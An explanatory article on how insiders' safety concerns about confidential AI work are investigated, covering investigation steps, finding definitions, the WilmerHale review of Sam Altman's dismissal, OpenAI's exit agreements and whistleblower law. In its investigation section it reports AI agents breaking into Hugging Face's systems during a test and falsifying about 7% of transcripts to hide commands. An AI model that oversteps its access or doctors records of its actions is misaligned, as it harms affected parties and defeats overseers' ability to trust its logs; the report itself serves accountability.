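# Investigating insiders' safety concerns in confidential AI research

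## How a safety concern is investigated when the work is secret

AI companies and government agencies keep much of their most advanced work secret, including unreleased models, the results of many safety tests and the logs of what went wrong in training. The people who can see a danger early are mostly insiders, meaning current or former employees and contractors with non-public knowledge of the work. An insider may suspect that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, that a model deceived the people testing it, or that a customer is using a system for something the contract forbids. An insider who reports this suspicion to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, is a whistleblower. Someone then has to find out whether the whistleblower is right, but secrecy limits who can check.

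Most of these inquiries begin inside the organisation. The International Organization for Standardization's guidance, *Internal investigations of organizations* (2023), defines an internal investigation as professional fact-finding, "initiated by or for an organization", into suspected wrongdoing, misconduct or noncompliance. The definition also covers an inquiry by a law firm that the organisation hires.

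### Concerns, protected disclosures and leaks

A safety concern is a good-faith belief that something is dangerous and ought to change. It need not allege that anyone broke a law. The definition in the US Department of Energy's *Employee Concern* covers any good-faith view that an activity, policy or practice of the department or its contractors "should be improved, modified, or terminated". This is much wider than the ISO definition. The difference matters in AI research because a model can behave dangerously while every employee follows every rule, and an investigator who looks only for broken rules would miss the danger.

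A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to advise the state on the most capable AI models, explains that existing protections tend to apply when the whistleblower raises an appropriate topic and follows the established reporting route. Statutes also commonly ask whether the whistleblower had reasonable grounds for the belief. These conditions don't require the concern to be true, so an honest mistake can be protected. Even an accurate warning can go unprotected if no statute covers the subject or the insider told the wrong person.

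A leak investigation tries to establish who gave confidential information to someone its owner had not cleared to receive it. It can succeed and still leave the safety concern unresolved. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, a spokesperson said that "our investigation confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information". A member of Congress, Greg Casar, said it looked as though the company was firing whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Both statements could be true, because a single email to an outside researcher can raise a well-founded concern, break a confidentiality agreement and, if the law covers that recipient, count as a protected disclosure.

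### What each kind of secrecy blocks

Commercial secrecy rests on trade-secret law and contracts. A trade secret is information that has value because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), its training data and its internal test results can all qualify. Employees also sign confidentiality agreements. In practice, these protections stop an insider from showing the evidence to an outside expert who could judge it. Some insiders will hold back even where they are free to talk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), on outside checks of whether AI companies follow their own safety rules, warns that staff might fear breaching a contract by sharing information with the reviewers.

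*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that trade secrecy can obstruct disclosure and that whistleblowing is one possible way round it. It also reports a contrary argument from the legal scholar Mark Lemley, who suggested that companies with legal protection for their software secrets would spend less on barriers such as encryption and might share more. That is plausible for sharing between business partners, but less reassuring for an employee who wants to show a regulator a test log.

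US securities law limits how companies can use confidentiality agreements. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's advice to companies, explains that Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce such an agreement. The rule could cover a report that investors were given false claims about a model's safety, but it probably wouldn't cover a report that a model is dangerous if nobody lied to investors about it.

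*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a proposal for checking whether states and companies comply with a future treaty, suggests agreed limits on what protected whistleblowers can disclose. Insiders could give a high-level description of the possible violation and enough information to investigate further, but they could not digitally transfer models, data or code outside a system built to keep them confidential. Investigators could start from that information, but they would still need access that someone else controls to settle the matter.

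Legal privilege lets an organisation withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, often including the findings of a law firm it hired to investigate. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a regulator can still ask an engineer what happened. But it can keep the lawyers' analysis, interview notes and conclusions from the public and the whistleblower. The law firm Debevoise tells companies that outside counsel may both strengthen privilege claims over an investigation and "provide a level of independence". Hiring outside counsel can therefore make the findings more credible but also easier to withhold.

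Government classification is the strictest of these regimes. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see the material, and disclosing it to anyone else can be a crime as well as a breach of contract. An outside AI expert without clearance cannot examine the system, and in some programmes cannot learn that it exists. An insider can lawfully take a concern to only a few officials and bodies, including inspectors general and certain committees of Congress.

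### The steps of an inquiry

The process starts with intake, when someone receives the concern and decides what to do with it. The US Department of Energy's employee concerns programme covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, under a DOE order (2019). According to DOE's *A simplified overview of the Employee Concerns Program (ECP) process*, the office that receives a concern can close it through transfer, informal resolution or dismissal, or it can choose an investigation or a referral. A concern can therefore be closed before anyone gathers evidence, and the person who makes that choice may have a stake in it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's whistleblowing channels for running through the legal team that would also respond on the company's behalf.

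A whistleblower's anonymity is hard to protect during an investigation of secret work, since only a handful of people may know the fact they reported. Debevoise advises investigators who know a whistleblower's identity not to share it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that all employees visit the outside verifier for the same length of time, so that a long conversation doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. It acknowledges that this is impractical for a company with 100,000 staff.

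The next step is to decide which events, dates and people the investigation will cover. In an internal investigation the organisation sets this scope, though a law firm or evaluator can negotiate it. In July 2026, for example, AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, then examined the agents' behaviour, mostly during the week from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states openly that their remit excluded earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process and its planned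 fixes. Many investigators do not disclose such limits, and a reader who misses them may think that sound findings cover more than they do.

Investigators also have to preserve the records before anyone deletes or overwrites them. The organisation's legal or technical staff usually control the records, and an outsider can seldom tell what disappeared before the inquiry began. In AI research, the system under investigation may itself have altered the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some part of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, for example by substituting a different command for the one that an agent appeared to run. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but investigators can no longer assume that a complete transcript is accurate. METR has since argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical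 infrastructure.

Access to logs and people comes next, and here the organisation's consent decides nearly everything unless the investigator has compulsory powers, the legal authority to demand documents or testimony. METR has described what a thorough outside inquiry into an AI incident would need. According to The Decoder, the list includes:

- the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
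- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- automated searches of the training data, for instance to see how often similar incidents occurred in training.

METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The full list is demanding, and companies have commercial reasons to refuse much of it. The investigators of the July attack received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total.

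Investigators use interviews to learn what logs leave out, such as whether a manager saw a warning and what he or she did about it. Staff decide how much to say, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* lists several reasons for employees to censor themselves, including collective rewards that depend on releasing a model or on the company's market value. The remedies it suggests include anonymous surveys and a clear explanation from management of what the confidentiality agreements do and do not cover. Interviewers also need technical knowledge, because a lawyer who cannot follow an engineer's answer will not ask the right next question. On a classified programme, both the lawyer and any technical adviser need clearance.

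Investigators must choose a standard of proof before reaching a finding. New York City's *Investigation Results* explains that the city's police oversight board requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, for a finding on the merits. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A private company can choose its own standard and not disclose it. These standards also suit past acts better than future dangers. Whether an engineer disabled the monitor is a yes-or-no question, but whether a model could escape its test environment is a matter of probability. A ten per cent chance of escape might be alarming even though it falls far short of more likely than not.

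When an investigation ends, the organisation usually decides who reads the report. OpenAI published its own findings on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigators (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the outside report, apart from the high-level scope and terms of the engagement. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, therefore stated at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their report did not confirm OpenAI's.

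In most systems, management is responsible for any remedy. At the Department of Energy, the investigator makes recommendations, advises managers and closes the concern. ISO's guidance also provides for interim measures and for monitoring whether the organisation carries out the final plan. If the remedy is secret too, the insider may never learn whether anything changed, and may go to a journalist for that reason alone. Debevoise warns companies of this risk and recommends responding promptly, with some explanation of the competing considerations.

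### Who may investigate

Who runs the inquiry affects each of these steps. The table sets out the usual position in the United States, and particular cases vary.

| Investigator | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Managers or security staff | Fast access to systems and colleagues, within internal limits | Low: they may be judging their own superiors |
| Board committee | Can demand almost anything the company holds, but relies on staff to explain it | Stands above management, yet has a duty to the company |
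| Hired law firm | Whatever the client provides, plus staff interviews | Outside the company, but the client pays, agrees the scope and controls the privilege |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Can refuse payment, but needs an invitation |
| Regulator or prosecutor | Compulsory powers within a legal remit, subject to privilege | Independent of the company, exposed to changes in political priorities |
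| Inspector general | Agency records, including classified ones | Inside the agency but separate from its management; the president can remove many of them |
| Legislature | Subpoenas and hearings, with classified matters behind closed doors | Independent of the company, but partisan |

Investigators seldom have both access and independence. The people who can open the relevant logs immediately work for the organisation under suspicion, while a Senate committee may need months to learn which logs to request. METR and its partners took no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but the company still decided whether to give them access.

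Officials with compulsory powers choose their cases, so some concerns may still go uninvestigated. Debevoise reports that SEC awards to whistleblowers fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, and that the current US administration has generally reduced enforcement. The Justice Department does give companies an incentive to report their own misconduct quickly. Under a 2024 pilot programme, a company that does so within 120 days of an internal complaint, and meets other conditions, qualifies for a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it.

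Investigators also rely on each other's work. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September 2026 about the Hugging Face incident and wider risks from AI agents. The Senate can issue subpoenas, whereas METR's staff had worked from material that OpenAI agreed to share.

### What a finding means

A concern is substantiated if there is enough evidence to show that it is true, disproved if there is enough to show that it is false, and unsubstantiated if there is not enough to show either. Press statements regularly blur these distinctions. *Outcomes of Allegations*, a set of definitions from British child-protection practice, distinguishes an unsubstantiated allegation, which the evidence can neither prove nor disprove, and which "is not the same as a false allegation". *Not Sustained*, from Chicago's inspector general, gives the term "not sustained"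 nearly the same meaning.

Other offices define these findings differently. DOE calls a concern *Unsubstantiated* when the manager has not been able to corroborate it, and *Partially Substantiated* when the manager has corroborated only part of it. The meaning of "unfounded" varies even more. In New York City, it means there is credible evidence that the officer did not do what the complaint alleged, while in the British definitions it can just mean that no evidence supports the allegation. If a company calls a concern unfounded without defining the term, readers cannot tell which meaning it intends.

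An investigation as a whole is inconclusive if it leaves open whether the concern was true, or if nobody outside it can check the evidence for its findings. An investigation that reaches a confident finding from secret evidence is therefore inconclusive for the public, however good the work was.

How much a finding of "no evidence" should reassure anyone depends on how likely the inquiry was to find a real problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a concern has a 30% chance of being true before the inquiry, and that the inquiry never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such concerns, 300 are true and 700 are false.

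A thorough inquiry catches 90% of real problems. It finds 270 of the 300 and misses 30. The 700 false concerns also produce no evidence, so 730 cases end that way, and the share of them that are true is

30 / (30 + 700) = 30 / 730 ≈ 4%.

Now suppose that a narrow scope and missing logs cut the catch rate to 30%. The inquiry finds 90 real problems and misses 210, which gives

210 / (210 + 700) = 210 / 910 ≈ 23%.

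With a prior probability *p* and a catch rate *d*, the probability that the concern is true after a finding of "no evidence" is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). This formula assumes that the inquiry never finds evidence for a false concern, but the assumption matters little here. If the inquiry wrongly found evidence for 10% of false concerns, the two results would be about 5% and 25%.

The thorough inquiry and the narrow one could issue the same one-line statement. An insider who knows which logs the investigators opened can estimate how likely they were to catch a problem and adjust their own estimate to match. An outsider often can't, and one who thought the two kinds of inquiry equally likely would lower their estimate to about 15%, half the starting figure.

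## The law firm's review of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, 2023–2024

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors had a duty to its mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. In a statement that day, quoted in Fortune (2023), they said, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work.

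Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in protest, and about 95% of staff signed a letter calling on the board to reinstate Altman and resign, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. On 21 November, OpenAI decided to rehire both men. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board; Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, left. The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to establish what had happened.

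### What insiders had told the directors

Much of the evidence came from executives who worked closely with Altman. Toner later testified that a starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns (Fortune, 2026). She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. The independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting material, and he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying consistently and of setting executives against one another. In a sworn pretrial deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer when he wrote it.

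Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and left Altman off the recipient list. He was worried about leaks, and he expected that Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. These precautions are understandable for an insider reporting on his own chief executive, but they're awkward for an investigation, because later investigators could read the memo only if someone had kept a copy.

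The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster* relayed a Washington Post report that the board had also received complaints from senior employees, who described Altman's treatment of staff as psychologically abusive. Transformer described reports that Altman had led one director to believe, wrongly, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*.

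These complaints are mostly about whether Altman told directors and colleagues the truth, rather than about dangerous models or skipped tests. At least one part of Sutskever's memo concerned both honesty and safety. It accused Altman of misrepresenting to Murati what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about sending a model called GPT-4 Turbo to an internal safety board. If directors can't rely on what the chief executive says about such checks, they can't oversee safety, even if every model turns out to be harmless.

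The best-known safety complaints from OpenAI staff came after WilmerHale had finished its review. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led the company's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned two months later, in May 2024. He said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was struggling for computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total.

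### The commission and the mandate

A special committee of two new directors oversaw the review: Bret Taylor, the board's chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. OpenAI (2023) announced that the committee had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. The firm reported to the committee, which made recommendations to the full board. Sutskever said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

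The order of events was a bigger problem than the choice of people. OpenAI had decided to rehire Altman 17 days before it retained the firm, so a damning result would have meant dismissing him a second time, against the declared wishes of nearly the whole staff. Simon Gaugush, an outside lawyer, said the review "feels more like a showpiece" to restore investors' and employees' confidence (Carlton Fields, *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*). He said this before WilmerHale had reported anything, so he was commenting on the incentives, not the quality of the work.

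On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete and published a summary of roughly 400 words. WilmerHale's mandate was to review the events around the dismissal. It looked at management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board and others that the firm identified itself. OpenAI said the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held "dozens" of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses.

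That is a lot of material for three months, but the counts don't show which allegations the lawyers tested or what standard of proof they used. OpenAI did not mention Sutskever's memo in the summary. He confirmed in his deposition that the investigators had interviewed him, but he felt too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

### What "did not mandate removal" decides

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his dismissal. It criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It found that they had believed removing him would ease internal management problems and had not expected to destabilise the company. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but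 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

This means that the board was free to dismiss Altman or keep him. A board can usually replace a chief executive without proving misconduct, so acting within its discretion doesn't imply that he did anything wrong. The statement that his conduct did not mandate removal would be true of a blameless executive, but also of one who had misled his directors several times, if the lawyers thought the lies weren't serious enough to require removal. OpenAI did not say how serious misconduct had to be to require it.

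WilmerHale also found that the board's public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, had accurately recounted the board's decision and reasons. The firm therefore accepted that the directors had acted for the reason they gave. OpenAI published no finding on whether the accusation was true, so by ordinary investigative definitions it is neither substantiated nor disproved. OpenAI did not call it unsubstantiated either.

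The finding on safety is also about motive. According to the summary, the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the speed of development, OpenAI's finances, or the company's statements to investors, customers and partners. That list omits statements to the board, the subject of the directors' complaint. A finding about why the directors acted also does not establish that OpenAI's safety practices were sound, though a reader could easily assume it does. The Japan Times (2024) reported that Altman "was cleared of any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired", which is close to the summary's meaning if the qualification after "wrongdoing" is kept.

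### Confidentiality and the written record

According to Transformer, the Washington Post reported that employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. The forum post *An OA update* contains a similar claim from an unnamed source, who also said the investigation's scope was limited to the firing. This is hearsay, and OpenAI's description of the mandate is somewhat broader. OpenAI said many employees had cooperated.

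If the Post was right, the gap matters because OpenAI, as the client, controlled the privilege over what employees told the firm. Altman was already back in charge as chief executive, and almost everyone in the office had signed a letter demanding his return. Some people with damaging information will talk anyway in that situation, but those with the most to lose are the most likely to stay quiet. Former staff faced a further obstacle because OpenAI's exit agreements restricted criticism of the company. OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors along with the findings, too late for anyone to use it in the review.

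OpenAI's account also leaves it unclear whether WilmerHale ever wrote a full report. The company said that the firm had "briefed the Special Committee several times" and referred to findings, but it did not mention a written report. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had submitted their report and that OpenAI had chosen to publish only a summary, though "report" may be a loose description of the briefings. This matters because a later board, a regulator or a court could ask for a document, whereas an oral briefing survives only in notes and in the memories of the few people who heard it.

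The review came before a judge in 2026. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competing AI company, had sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission. Before the trial, he asked the court to exclude the WilmerHale findings, arguing in part that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers mostly agreed in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She let OpenAI's witnesses say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not tell jurors that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because testing that claim would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself".

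She also saw no basis for admitting the press release about the findings. The five exhibits in dispute included board resolutions and emails about media coverage, but no report by WilmerHale. A report may still exist, because OpenAI could have withheld it as privileged. Her order shows that a company may struggle to use a private review as evidence in its favour when the other side can't examine how the investigators reached their view. It did not criticise the firm's work.

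### The new board's case and its critics

Taylor announced that the board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were "the right leaders for OpenAI". He told reporters that the review had found the old board to have acted in good faith, and that the dispute was "simply a breakdown in trust". The new directors had heard findings that outsiders hadn't, so their confidence is some evidence that they were right. D'Angelo's position is perhaps the best evidence for their conclusion, since he had voted to dismiss Altman and now sat on the board that backed him. He may have changed his mind about the facts or decided that the company would not survive a second dismissal.

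Toner and McCauley answered in March 2024 that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They objected that the behaviour they had complained about disqualified a chief executive, whether or not it compelled the board to remove him. They did not argue that WilmerHale had missed a dangerous model.

The dispute resumed in The Economist that May, when Taylor and Summers replied to an article on AI regulation that the two former directors had published there. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated replacing Altman. Their claim goes further than the published summary, which covered the old board's reasons and did not assess OpenAI's safety. They also said they had found Altman forthcoming. That is relevant to whether he should run the company now, but it is weak evidence of how he had treated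 the old board, especially since he knew the new directors were reviewing his candour.

### What later reporting and sworn testimony added

Journalists and campaigners kept returning to the question. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published a long compilation called "The OpenAI Files". *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) notes that much of it had already appeared in the press. The article also cites the journalist Karen Hao's reporting that Murati told staff in 2023 she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most work). The compilation made scattered allegations easier to find, but the two groups could not compel OpenAI to disclose anything.

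MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk's lawyers documents about the dismissal. That October, Gonzalez Rogers upheld an order for Sutskever to hand over a second memo, about Brockman, which the old board had also reviewed before it dismissed Altman (MLex, 2025).

At the trial in May 2026, jurors heard from most of the people behind the original complaints. In recorded testimony, Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reported. Sutskever stood by his memo and said he had considered removing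 Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said he had later signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to hold the company together, so his reversal in 2023 did not retract what he had written. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his legal fees, which would have given him a reason to go easier on the company.

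This testimony fits WilmerHale's finding of a breakdown in trust and gives the reasons that OpenAI left out of the summary. It also clarifies the safety question. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. The board had received this claim through Sutskever in 2023, and the testimony adds a sworn account from the person who says Altman told her.

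It is less certain whether a model skipped the review. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without one. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, but he had no knowledge of the facts himself and was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove them.

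The deposition also supported WilmerHale's criticism of the old board's process. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. Much of his 52-page memo came from Murati, and he had not checked several of her claims with the people involved, including Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he answered that it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and described secondhand knowledge as an invitation to investigate further. Murati's claims may still be true, and she has since repeated some of them under oath. But the directors could have tested the allegations in a few conversations before acting on them, had they been willing to risk Altman hearing about it.

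Musk's lawyers used the former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the court did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the board that dismissed him.

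## Exit agreements and company reporting channels after 2024

While WilmerHale was reviewing Altman's dismissal, OpenAI was still asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Few outsiders knew, because the agreement also barred signatories from mentioning it. The news site Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, two months after the review ended, and then published some of the documents.

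### How the exit agreements worked

A non-disparagement clause covers more than a confidentiality agreement, including opinions and publicly known facts. Under OpenAI's clause, which had no end date, a former researcher who told a newspaper that the company was careless about safety could be in breach without revealing anything confidential.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a forum post with excerpts from the documents, quotes a promise to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". According to Vox's first report, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a silent former employee had no concerns or had signed the agreement. The "canaries" in the post's title are a partial workaround. People publicly declare that they are under no secret agreement,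 and take the declaration down if they sign one.

OpenAI used employees' equity to enforce the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses in its exit agreements. Equity, a share in the company, often made up most of an employee's expected compensation, and it vested, or became theirs, once they had worked there long enough. According to Vox, a separation letter told departing employees that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested equity. A release is ordinarily a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also contained the two clauses. In return for signing, employees only kept equity they had already earned.

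In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing OpenAI employees had seven days to sign their exit paperwork before it expired. When one asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. One who refused and consulted a lawyer then received a different threat, that he would be unable to take part in future tender offers, the sales a private company arranges so that holders can turn their equity into cash. OpenAI could therefore put pressure on former staff without cancelling their units, because someone excluded from these sales might own units worth millions of dollars and have no way to sell them.

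Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He refused to sign the exit agreement. TIME valued the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could state his opinion of OpenAI but couldn't disclose confidential evidence to support it.

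### OpenAI's reversal in May 2024

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the threat. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents for OpenAI's equity holding company, and those documents gave OpenAI wide powers to take equity back. His signature shows that he approved the documents, though not that he read every clause. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge.

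According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor. His declaration accompanied a brief that former employees tried to file in Musk's lawsuit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers left the accusation untested when she refused to accept the brief, partly because it contained factual assertions that didn't help her decide the legal questions.

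On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, it also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses and promised to remove them from its standard exit paperwork. It made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees.

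The reversal also left open whether former employees could sell their shares in future tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change. That would reassure someone who had joined a competitor more than someone who planned to criticise the company. If OpenAI never cancelled any equity, Kokotajlo lost none by refusing, but he could not have known that at the time.

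Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some agreements, and some employees understood that they could not disclose those terms. The company said in 2024 that it had never tied them to equity and would stop using them.

### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, that referred to a formal complaint. The Washington Post obtained the letter and reported on it that month.

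The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, the ban on impeding reports to the SEC. The whistleblowers' lawyers listed four alleged breaches in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
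- a duty to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law
- a waiver of the money that whistleblowers can receive for a successful report.

OpenAI's public statements in May had dealt mainly with the first of these. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and require it to tell past and current employees about their right to report.

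The SEC can act on the wording of an agreement without proof that it silenced anyone. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to get its lawyers' approval before discussing them outside the company, although the agency knew of nobody this had stopped. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a recent parallel to the waiver of awards, in which the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that let former staff take part in SEC investigations but barred them from receiving whistleblower money. These cases suggest that the allegations against OpenAI were plausible in law. They do not establish whether OpenAI's contracts contained all four defects, and the complaint itself remained confidential.

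A 2016 federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), protects insiders from liability under trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers secrets disclosed in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. An engineer who suspected from an internal test log that the company had misled investors could therefore show the log to a lawyer.

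The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, and it does not excuse hacking into files to get evidence. It also applies only if the person suspects that someone broke the law, so an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but lawful may have no immunity even when talking to a public official.

Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August 2024. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, how often employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed each disclosure. An answer to the last question would have shown how any consent requirement worked in practice.

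No SEC penalty or settlement with OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential and can close them without an announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it investigated and found too little to act on, is still investigating, or never opened a case.

### The Right to Warn letter and the trade-secret objection

The gap between illegal and dangerous was a central complaint in an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous. The other two had worked at Google DeepMind, and one of them still did. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies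 to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let these people raise concerns openly, including in public, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property stayed protected.
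4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

One objection to employees going public is that they may give away trade secrets. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees to reveal them, except in protected disclosures, and cites the technology's implications for US national security. The worry is reasonable, because a description of how a model gets around a safeguard could help an attacker as well as a regulator, and nobody can take it back once it is public.

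The signatories had anticipated this. They excluded trade secrets from the third principle and accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also agreed that once an adequate anonymous process like the one described in the second principle existed, insiders should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

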